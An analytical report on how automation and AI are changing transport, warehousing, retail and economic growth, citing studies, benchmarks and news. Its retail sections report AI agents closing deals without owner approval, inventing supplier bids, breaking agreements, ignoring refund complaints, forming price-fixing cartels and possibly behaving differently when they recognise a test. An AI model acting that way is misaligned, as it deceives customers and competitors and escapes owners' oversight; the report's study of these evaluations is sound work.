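Other companies are at an earlier stage on American long-haul routes. Kodiak plans to start driverless deliveries for IKEA between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2026, and Volvo and Waabi are testing trucks on the same route, FleetOwner reports. Kodiak already works with Atlas Energy Solutions, which hauls sand to oilfields in the Permian basin and should have 100 of Kodiak's driverless vehicles by mid-2027. Like mine haul trucks, the sand-hauling vehicles benefit from repeated routes with little other traffic.

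Chinese companies such as KargoBot and Pony.ai have developed convoys in which a person drives the first truck and driverless ones follow. A convoy with four followers cuts the hours people spend driving by 80%, even though the software only has to follow the lead truck. But a convoy only suits customers with several loads going the same way at the same time. China is further ahead with small driverless delivery vans, and companies such as Neolix and Zelos had thousands of them on public roads by late 2025.

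### Ports, rail, ships, aircraft and deliveries

Other kinds of transport have different obstacles:

- **Ports.** Rotterdam has used driverless vehicles to move containers since the 1990s. Converting an old terminal is expensive and disrupts its work, and dockworkers can resist. The contract for ports on the US east and Gulf coasts, which runs to 2030, restricts full automation. People also still fasten many containers to ships by hand.
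- **Rail.** Many metros run without drivers, as do Rio Tinto's ore trains, because their tracks are closed to other traffic. Most railways have level crossings, mixed traffic and several signalling systems. On freight trains, as at Rio Tinto, automation would also save little labour per tonne.
- **Shipping.** Software can steer a ship across an ocean, but the crew also repairs engines and fights fires days away from port. About 20 people can run a ship that carries thousands of containers, so removing them saves little per container.
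- **Aviation.** Autopilots control most of an airline flight. Pilots are there largely for rare emergencies, in which software would have to prove itself at least as safe. The European Union's aviation regulator concluded in 2025 that there wasn't enough evidence to let one pilot fly alone while the other rests.
- **Last-mile delivery.** A driverless van can reach the kerb, but someone still has to get the parcel through a gate, up the stairs and to the right door. Many Chinese vans avoid this by taking parcels to neighbourhood collection points. Delivery drones fly over the obstacles but carry only small loads.

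### What the forecasts got wrong

Early forecasts for driverless cars were far too optimistic. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016, John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that most of its rides would be driverless by 2021. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, expected more than a million robotaxis in 2020. In 2018, Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day, with production planned over the next few years. In early 2026, Waymo was providing about 70,000 trips a day.

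Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses one explanation for the slow progress of driverless cars, from Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: a driving system can only improve as fast as its developers can test it on real roads. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human chess player after a few hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because each improvement had to work in traffic before the cars could collect new data in harder places. If other robots have to learn in the same way, they may also take decades.

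Progress on self-driving cars became much faster once they were safe enough to run without a driver. Google started its project in 2009, and 15 years later Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week. Less than two years after that, it was giving ten times as many. In September 2026, it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at once (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Once a company has developed the driving software, it can copy it to every car it builds, so extrapolating from the first 15 years would have missed the growth that followed.

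Extrapolating from the fastest years also overestimates growth. Waymo's weekly rides grew 25-fold between May 2023 and April 2025. eWeek calculated that at this rate they could reach a million by early 2026, but they reached about half that. In California, Waymo's most established state, rides in September 2026 were only 50% higher than a year earlier, according to Hubbard.

Aurora has also fallen behind its forecasts, but by less. Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary* (2026) reports that in late 2024 Aurora planned to have tens of driverless trucks by the end of 2025. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reports that the company had five by October 2025 and expected ten by the end of the year.

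Forecasts of Waymo's growth depend heavily on the choice of trend. Waymo would reach a million rides a day in early 2028 if rides kept growing tenfold every 21 months, but not until 2032 if they grew 50% a year. New cities could push growth above California's rate, while a shortage of cars, weak demand or another long suspension could push it below.

For other robots, the length of the first stage depends largely on how much harm a failure can do. A driverless car needs millions of miles of evidence because one mistake can kill someone. A robot that sorts parcels behind a fence can start paid work while it still makes errors, so it may not need a 15-year trial. Robots that work close to people or repair dangerous machinery are more like cars.

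## Automation in retail, wholesale and warehousing

Robots have spread much further in warehouses than on public roads or in shops, partly because a dropped parcel rarely injures anyone. Trade also involves a lot of work that doesn't require handling goods, such as choosing suppliers, setting prices and answering complaints, and language models can already do much of it.

The table matches the parts of the sector's work with the closest occupations in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey for May 2023.

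| Part of the work | Closest occupation | US jobs (millions, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and pricing | Buyers and purchasing agents | 0.5 |
| Selling | Retail salespersons | 3.7 |
| Checkout | Cashiers | 3.3 |
| Customer service | Customer service representatives | just under 3 |
| Shelf stocking and warehouse picking | Stockers and order fillers | just under 3 |
| Unloading and moving goods | Hand labourers and freight movers | about 3 |

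The match is rough because the survey covers all industries. Many customer service representatives work for banks, for example. The survey also groups shelf stockers and warehouse pickers into one occupation. It has no category for returns, which need someone to decide on the refund and someone to inspect and repack the item.

### Shelves that come to the worker

In a traditional warehouse, pickers spend much of their time walking. If a picker walks for 30 seconds to reach each item and takes 15 seconds to find and scan it, she picks 80 items an hour. If the shelves came to her without delay, she could pick 240.

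In Amazon's goods-to-person system, a low robot drives under a fabric bookcase called a pod, lifts it and carries it to a station at the edge of the storage area, navigating by markers on the floor. A worker takes out the item, and the robot carries the pod away. Amazon spreads its stock almost at random across the pods so that two stations rarely need the same one.

Amazon acquired the technology in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems. By October 2026 it had more than a million robots, most of which only move things, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). These robots are largely classical automation, since they don't need to recognise what is on the shelves. Amazon told reporters that DeepFleet, a newer set of AI models that directs the robots' traffic, has cut travel time by 10%, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026).

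### Why picking mixed objects is hard

Only a few thousand of Amazon's robots are arms that pick up products or parcels. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes why handling products is difficult for robots. One warehouse can hold more than a million different products, and new ones keep arriving, so a robot often lacks information about an item's exact shape or softness. The items are packed tightly behind elastic bands, which stop them falling out but also obstruct the cameras.

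The team at Amazon built a robot for stowing, or putting new stock into the pods. Cameras photograph the pod, and software estimates how much space the robot could make in each compartment. A learned model then chooses an item likely to fit. One machine holds the elastic band aside while an arm pushes the contents over with a thin aluminium plank and feeds in the item between two small conveyor belts. The arm uses force sensors to detect when to stop pushing.

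Amazon's robots had stowed over 500,000 items by May 2025, at about human speed, according to Hudson and colleagues. Amazon designed them to handle 80% of its products and to stow 300 items an hour for more than 20 hours a day. At that rate, about 5,100 robots could do 80% of the 14 billion stows that Amazon's workers do by hand each year. But a person still has to check each item and place it on the conveyor, and one person can feed only three robots. If people also stow 300 items an hour, the robots would save two-thirds of the labour on the items they handle, or 53% of all stowing labour, before counting maintenance.

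Picking an item out of a pod is harder, because other items may hide it. In early 2025, Amazon's Vulcan robot received 6,561 picking requests that software had already screened for suitability. It attempted 5,157 and succeeded in 4,690, which is 91% of attempts but 71% of requests, Huxiu reports. In most of the other cases, the software couldn't identify the item or find a safe way to grip it. Another robot then had to carry the pod to a human worker, which added a trip and could worsen congestion.

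Robots had done much worse a decade earlier. The winner of Amazon's 2016 picking contest handled about 100 items an hour, while a person handled about 400, according to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016). Sealed parcels are easier for robots to pick than loose products. Amazon's Robin arm lifts them from a pile with suction cups, and *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) explains how a model trained on earlier picks predicts which grip will work. In a production test with about 1.16 million picks for each method, the model succeeded 93.7% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the best hand-written rules. A gain of this size would have prevented about 29 million failures across the two billion parcels Robin had handled by then.

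Amazon expects to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. But announcements can be misleading. In October 2025 the company announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms, but it had stopped using the system by February 2026, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

### Amazon's hiring plans

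Internal documents The New York Times saw in 2025 suggest that robots would let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents per item (Fortune, 2025). The documents put the number at 600,000 by 2033. *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (JawaPos, 2026) notes that these are jobs Amazon would otherwise have added, not planned layoffs. Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's ideas, not the company's hiring strategy, according to *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era* (Business News This Week).

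Tye Brady, Amazon's chief roboticist, told Fortune (2025) that the workforce of a 1,000-person warehouse would not shrink, because robots would let the warehouse process more orders and people would still be needed to handle errors. His claim is compatible with the documents. Amazon estimates that its newest robotic warehouses will be 25% more productive, so they could ship the same number of orders with 20% fewer hours of work. But a warehouse that shipped 25% more orders would still need all 1,000 people. Amazon had about 1.58 million employees worldwide at the end of 2025.

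The robots also change the risk of injury. An *ILR Review* study of Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2019 found 40% fewer severe injuries in those with robots but 77% more minor ones, perhaps because people worked faster. These warehouses used mobile robots, so the study provides little evidence about the newer arms.

### Checkouts and shop shelves

Self-checkout saves shops labour mainly by having customers do the scanning, but it also makes theft easier and leads to honest mistakes. Adrian Beck, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, estimated in 2022 that self-checkout accounted for up to 23% of retailers' unexplained stock losses. If a till takes $1,000 an hour and a cashier costs $20 an hour, extra losses of 2% of sales cancel the saved wage, before counting the cost of the machine and an attendant.

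Some chains have cut back on self-checkout. In 2024 the American discount chain Dollar General removed it from most of its shops, and most Target shops limited it to purchases of ten items or fewer. Self-checkout remains common elsewhere, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of cashiers to fall by about 10% over a decade.

Amazon tried to remove the checkout from its Go shops, which opened to the public in 2018. Cameras and shelf sensors recorded what each customer took, and the system charged them when they left. The technology news site The Information reported in 2024 that about 1,000 people in India helped to check purchases, and that they had reviewed 70% of purchases in 2022. Amazon disputed this account and said that the reviewers mainly labelled data to improve the system. It dropped the technology from its larger Fresh supermarkets in 2024, and in January 2026 it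 announced that it would close its Go and Fresh shops. It still sells the system to stadiums, hospitals and other businesses, where a small range of products and long queues make it more useful.

Shelf-scanning robots have had mixed success. Walmart put them in about 500 shops but ended the contract in 2020 because employees could find missing stock about as well. People also still have to restock the shelves after a scan. In Japan, Telexistence's robots restock drinks in several hundred convenience stores. They work behind the fridge, away from customers, and handle bottles and cans of a few standard shapes. When a robot fails, a worker in the Philippines takes control remotely.

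### Shopping agents and automated negotiation

An AI shopping agent searches for products that fit a request, compares them and, if the shopper allows it, places the order. China leads in using these agents because its largest apps combine shopping, payment and delivery. Chatbot links led to about 5% of purchases on the video and shopping app Douyin in October 2026, and to more than 20% for products such as supplements, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Singles Day shopping festival puts AI selling power to the test*. Nearly 80 million people used the online retailer JD.com's assistant for that autumn's sales, more than three times as many as in 2025. In November, Amazon brought Alexa for Shopping, which combines a customer's preferences and purchase history with price tracking, to Canada, according to *Amazon launches AI shopping assistant in Canada* (Toneguzzi, 2026).

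These agents mostly save the shopper's time, which doesn't count towards the sector's work hours. They save paid labour when they answer questions that a salesperson would have answered. They can also increase warehouse work by moving sales online.

Software can also negotiate with suppliers. In 2021, Walmart tested a chatbot from Pactum with 89 suppliers in Canada. Walmart's buyers had no time to negotiate individually with most small suppliers, so even modest discounts were worthwhile. The chatbot reached agreements with 64% of the suppliers and saved an average of 1.5%. It worked largely from structured scripts, so the result didn't depend on today's language models.

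Language models can bargain more freely. The AI developer Anthropic had its Claude models trade goods on behalf of its staff. The models made offers and closed deals without asking the owners for approval. A company would normally set a price limit and require approval for unusual contracts, because a bad deal can be hard to cancel.

### Customer service agents

Customer service is easier to automate than selling in a shop, since most of it already happens by text or phone. In 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled two-thirds of its customer chats in its first month, equal to the work of 700 full-time staff. In 2025 its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed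 a plan to cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, because it still needed the staff to handle calls.

The share of chats that an assistant handles can overstate the labour saved. Suppose two chats in three are simple and take five minutes each, while the third takes 20. An assistant that handles all the simple chats saves only a third of the work. It saves even less if customers call back because its answer was wrong.

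### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, opened a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office to test whether a language model could run a small business. *Project Vend* describes how Claudius, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran it for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius could search the web, contact wholesalers, set prices, keep notes and chat with customers. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesalers without telling the agent.

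Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it lost about $200 of its starting balance of roughly $1,000. It ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it set prices without checking what they would cost. Customers also talked it into discounts. After one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time, it also said it would deliver products in person.

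Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase, with newer models and shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with losses became rare. Claudius now had access to each item's purchase price, and the developers required it to check prices and delivery times before replying to a request. Anthropic found that these procedures were among the most effective changes.

A second agent that acted as chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and this agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Because both agents used the same model, they had many of the same weaknesses. The two agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. People still had to stock the shelves and help the agents resolve disputes.

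Results from friendly offices may not hold elsewhere. Futurism reports that journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded a similar system to give away its stock, and that it also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson had told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think people could do much better than the agent in Anthropic's office. But his company develops such agents, and the office provided loyal customers and free premises.

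### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also tests models in simulation, where it can repeat a year of business under the same conditions. In its Vending-Bench 2 test, an agent running a vending machine starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its location and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. It must find suppliers, negotiate by email, stock the machine and set prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000.

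Claude Opus 4.6 ended with just over $8,000 in February 2026. In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on the same street, and Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is 18% of the human estimate, which was calculated rather than measured by having people take the test. The comparison is also unfair to Opus 5 because it had to share customers with rivals.

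The models' methods would get a real company into trouble. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with competitors and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less than its predecessors, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A model may behave differently if it recognises a simulation, but a retailer would still need to check how its agent makes money as well as how much it makes.

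### A shop with an AI manager

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. It gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and two human employees, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna chose an odd mix of books, games and too many candles, and that the shop had no price tags.

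By September the balance had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below the cost of running the model, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Five months' rent comes to $37,500, so rent could explain most of the loss if Luna pays it from this budget. A new shop with a human manager might also have lost money, but some errors were clearly Luna's. In photographs of the floor, it repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked an employee to remove it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the policy it had written.

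Andon Labs has had trouble with other models too. At its café in Stockholm, Google's Gemini lost $6,000 before a GPT model replaced it, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

### Trading and handling

At Andon Market, the AI agent Luna contacts suppliers and tracks deliveries, while people unpack the goods, tidy the shelves and watch the door. Work across the whole sector divides in the same way between trading and physical tasks. Language models are well suited to trading because its inputs and outputs are mostly text and numbers. They still show poor judgement, weak memory and dishonest tactics, but spending limits and human approval can partly contain these problems.

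But most of the sector's jobs involve handling goods or serving customers in person. Buying and customer service account for about a fifth of the roughly 16 million jobs in the table at the start. If language models halved the hours worked in these two occupations and changed nothing else, total hours would fall by about 10%. Shopping agents could add to this by replacing salespeople's advice, but workers would still have to pack the orders.

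Purchasing and picking will probably be automated at different speeds. A retailer can give a purchasing agent to every branch as soon as it trusts the software, but to automate picking it has to buy and maintain robot arms for each warehouse. In the early trial of Vulcan, Amazon's picking robot, people still had to pick more than a quarter of the items that Amazon had selected for the robot.

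## From automated tasks to automated sectors

A job can survive after a model takes over most of its tasks, because somebody still has to do the rest. Suppose a small shop has one assistant on duty for 12 hours a day, and she spends five of those hours answering questions and ordering stock. A language model could do both, but the shop would still need her to unpack deliveries, serve customers and lock up. The shop would save no staff hours unless it opened for less time or shared her with another shop.

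Larger workplaces can combine the remaining tasks into fewer jobs. If ten dispatchers at a freight company spend 80% of their time on work that a model can do, two people could handle the rest, provided the model's work needs little checking. The company might still keep all ten if cheaper dispatching brought in five times as much freight.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read medical images better than people. The economist Qiu points out in *No big bang* (2026) that ten years later there are more radiologists, and they earn more. Qiu's explanation is that faster image reading made radiologists' other work, such as talking to patients and working with other doctors, more valuable. Growing demand for scans could also explain the increase.

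### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, applies similar reasoning to the whole economy, treating production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

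Under Hulten's theorem, a small productivity gain in one sector raises the whole economy's productivity by the gain times the sector's share of the economy. Transport and warehousing make up 3.3% of US GDP, so a 10% gain there adds about 0.33%. The same gain adds 0.12% in mining and 0.95% in manufacturing. If all four sectors, including trade, achieve it, the total is about 2.7%.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use this rule to calculate how much AI adds to productivity. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI can help with or take over 30% of the economy's human work, measured by pay. Firms actually use it for 40% of that work, or 12% of the total, and it makes this work about 36% cheaper, which is 0.45 on the logarithmic scale that the rule uses. Labour receives 60% of national income, so the productivity gain is

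0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3%. GDP rises by more, 8.3%, because the amount of capital also increases. The paper comes from an institute run by Anthropic, and its scenarios cover only cognitive work. They leave out advances in robotics.

### If a quarter of the economy became free

For large changes, the result also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to something that becomes cheaper relative to other things. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% fall in the relative price of freight raises the amount of freight people use, relative to everything else, by about 0.5%. With an elasticity of zero, the proportions stay the same whatever happens to prices. For example, a car body needs the same amount of steel however cheap the steel becomes to deliver.

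Mining, manufacturing, transport and trade make up 26.6% of US GDP, or about a quarter. Suppose they no longer needed any labour, machines or energy. Out of every 100 workers, 25 could then move to the rest of the economy, which would have 100 workers instead of 75 and could produce a third more (1/0.75 = 1.33). If the elasticity of substitution between the two parts is zero, total output also rises by a third.

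With an elasticity of 0.5, people can also replace some of the goods that remain scarce with free ones. Output is then

output = 1 / (0.25/*x* + 0.75/*z*),

where *x* is the quantity from the part that becomes free and *z* is the quantity from the rest. Both start at 1. As *x* grows without limit, the first term disappears. The extra workers raise *z* to 1.33, so output is 1.33/0.75 = 1.78, a rise of 78%.

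These results assume that the displaced workers find equally productive work and have enough equipment to do it. If they stay idle, *z* remains at 1, and output rises by only a third with an elasticity of 0.5 and not at all with an elasticity of zero. In general, if a share *s* of the economy becomes free and the elasticity is *σ*, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*)) to the power 1/(1 − *σ*) when workers and capital move, and to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*) when they don't.

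| Elasticity | Rise in output if freed workers and capital stay idle | Rise in output if they move to other work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 78% |
| 0.75 | 137% | 216% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

An elasticity of 1 or more is implausible for the whole economy, since even unlimited free deliveries can't replace a surgeon. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, partly because most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are well below 1. They also point out that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If cheap computing had easily replaced other inputs, its share should have risen.

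Jones and Tonetti calculate that making all software free would raise GDP by only 2%, given that software is about 2% of GDP and assuming an elasticity of 0.5. Automating all cognitive labour at no cost would raise GDP by 18%, given that this labour is a third of GDP and assuming an elasticity of 0.3. In this calculation, however, the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, with no extra capital, GDP in the same model would rise by about 48%. How much a country gains from automating office work therefore depends heavily on whether its former office workers can do other work.

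Even if the four sectors were fully automated, their products would not be free, because robots, fuel and land cost money. If labour receives 60% of these sectors' value added, as it does in the economy as a whole, eliminating labour costs alone would free resources worth 16% of GDP. If the economy also built enough capital to employ the displaced workers, output would rise by 19% with an elasticity of zero and 42% with an elasticity of 0.5. Actual gains would be smaller, because the machines that replaced the workers would also cost money.

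Weak links also make losses larger than gains, and Jones warns that damage to a single link can be very costly. With an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as much transport would raise US output by only 3%, but losing nine-tenths of it would reduce output by 23%. A sector's share of GDP is therefore a reasonable guide to the value of a small improvement, but a poor measure of how much the economy depends on that sector.

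### How fast growth could accelerate

Past automation mattered because it kept spreading to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if it had stopped spreading in 1987, while existing machines kept improving, productivity growth over the next 30 years would have been at least 57% lower in car manufacturing and 50% lower in retail. In their simulations of the future, US growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as the computer industry did, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this faster simulation, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

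These estimates depend on uncertain data. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated each year. They find that, across private business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but this minimum falls to 0.1 points if automation was actually half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. Their faster simulation also requires mining trucks and robot hands to improve as fast as computers did.

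Some people who follow AI expect much faster growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to the weight economists give to bottlenecks.

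### Growth if machines can do all the work

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, given enough computing power and energy. He divides work into bottleneck work and accessory work. An economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. Likely examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods. Accessory work, such as crafts or fine dining, can stay at its present level without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive.

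If computing resources keep growing, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work in this model, though people may work alongside it. Total output becomes

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the stock of computing resources, *H* is the amount of computing that would replace all human labour, adjusted downwards for accessory work, and *A* is the output from each unit. Since *Q* grows and *H* does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages don't fall to zero. If the computing and energy needed to do an hour of a fitter's work cost $12, a fitter can still earn about $12 an hour, but this wage stops rising with the economy.

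Much of the work in mining, manufacturing and freight would be bottleneck work by this definition, so Restrepo's result depends on machines doing it. His model treats the energy and computing for physical work as a single resource and gives no dates, so it is little help in estimating how long it would take to build the robots.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, model the case where machines can build more machines without people. In a simple version, the number of machines grows at a rate of

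growth = *sA* − *d*,

where *s* is the share of output that goes into new machines, *A* is how many machines each machine can build in a year, and *d* is the share that wears out. If each machine can build half a machine, 40% of output goes into new ones and 5% wear out, the stock grows by 15% a year and doubles in about five years. If each machine can build only a tenth of a machine, the stock shrinks by 1% a year. Rapid growth thus requires a fast and complete supply chain as well as capable robots.

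Natural resources could slow this growth. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely soon, because natural resources account for less than 5% of income and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. In their model with a fixed supply of land, growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to land and labour, or to land alone if production no longer needs people. With progress of 1% a year, growth would be about 1.5% if capital receives 33% of income and land and labour receive the rest, but 20% if capital receives 95% and land receives the rest.

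The models of Restrepo and of Trammell and Korinek contradict Jones less than their conclusions suggest, because Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines can do every task. But Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building, for at least several decades. So the disagreement is largely about how soon machines will be able to do such work cheaply.

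Office automation could bring that date forward by making physical labour more expensive. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and wages in other occupations are 34% higher than they would be without AI. Trammell and Korinek note that rising wages eventually make robots profitable even if the robots don't improve. Under the assumptions used earlier for factory robots, a worker who costs $30 an hour would cost $40, while higher pay for the improved humanoid's technician would raise the robot's cost only from $22 to $24. The saving would double from $8 an hour to $16. But wages in physical jobs could rise much less if many displaced office workers moved into them.

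### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how much paid freelance work AI can do. It gives AI agents projects that professionals have already completed for pay, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the 21% that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored.

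The labour that customers save depends on how long it takes to check and redo the agent's work, as well as on its 41% success rate. Suppose 100 projects take a freelancer ten hours each. If someone spends an hour checking each of the agent's results and people redo the 59 that fail, the total is 690 hours, a saving of 31%. If checking takes four hours, the total is 990 hours, a saving of 1%. But a failed project may contain useful parts that let a person finish it in less than ten hours, which would increase the saving.

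The index is strong evidence that AI can now complete whole projects at a computer, which is harder than doing isolated tasks. Because the projects involve no physical work, the index is only weak evidence about mines and warehouses, and the 17-fold improvement in about a year doesn't imply that robots improved at a similar rate.

### Employment and hiring

Studies of employment have found effects mainly among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work language models could do. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower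 than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%.

The gap arose mainly because companies hired fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. This is consistent with AI being the cause, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it is. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. However, the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

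A study by France's central bank and the business school HEC Paris measured hiring instead of employment. It combined administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of companies' AI use, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell after November 2022 by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed. That gap was 20.8 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for people over 50.

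But the companies that used AI most did not reduce their total workforce significantly compared with others, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*. This is compatible with the fall in hiring because fewer young people also left their jobs, with departures from permanent contracts down 23% in the most exposed occupations. If a company with 100 young employees used to hire 20 and lose 20 a year, it would now hire about 14 and lose about 15, so its young workforce would shrink by only about 1% a year. The researchers measured companies' use of AI only in early 2026, well after hiring had begun to diverge, so they can't establish that AI caused the difference.

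Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), from the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider cause. Alliancy also cites research in Denmark, where companies reorganised tasks with no detectable average change in pay or hours. Differences in labour law, economic conditions and what each study measured could explain some of the disagreement. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that researchers can't yet determine AI's total effect, because too little time has passed and companies' use of it remains modest.

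Surveys of companies also suggest modest effects so far. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of the users had already seen productivity gains. They expected larger gains and a moderate reduction in employment over the next three years. In a separate euro-area survey reported by Banque de France (2026), manufacturers and service companies that used AI more tended to expect faster job growth, while the pattern in trade was unclear. The link between AI use and expected job growth could be because growing companies are quicker to adopt AI.

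### What the employment studies miss in the physical sectors

These studies measure exposure to software, so they can detect changes in the offices of mining companies, factories, hauliers and shops, but not the replacement of a welder by a robot. For a follow-up to the French study, researchers had AI agents rate how well generative AI could perform 16,740 skills on its own, then lowered the scores for work that needs experience or human contact. Accounting staff scored 99 out of 100. In industry, engineers and technical managers scored 66 and manual workers 28, according to Clubic's *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*.

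The samples also cover the four sectors unevenly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample has a larger share of manufacturing and wholesale workers than the US economy does, and a smaller share of retail workers. Genre and Parpais's survey leaves out wholesale and retail trade.

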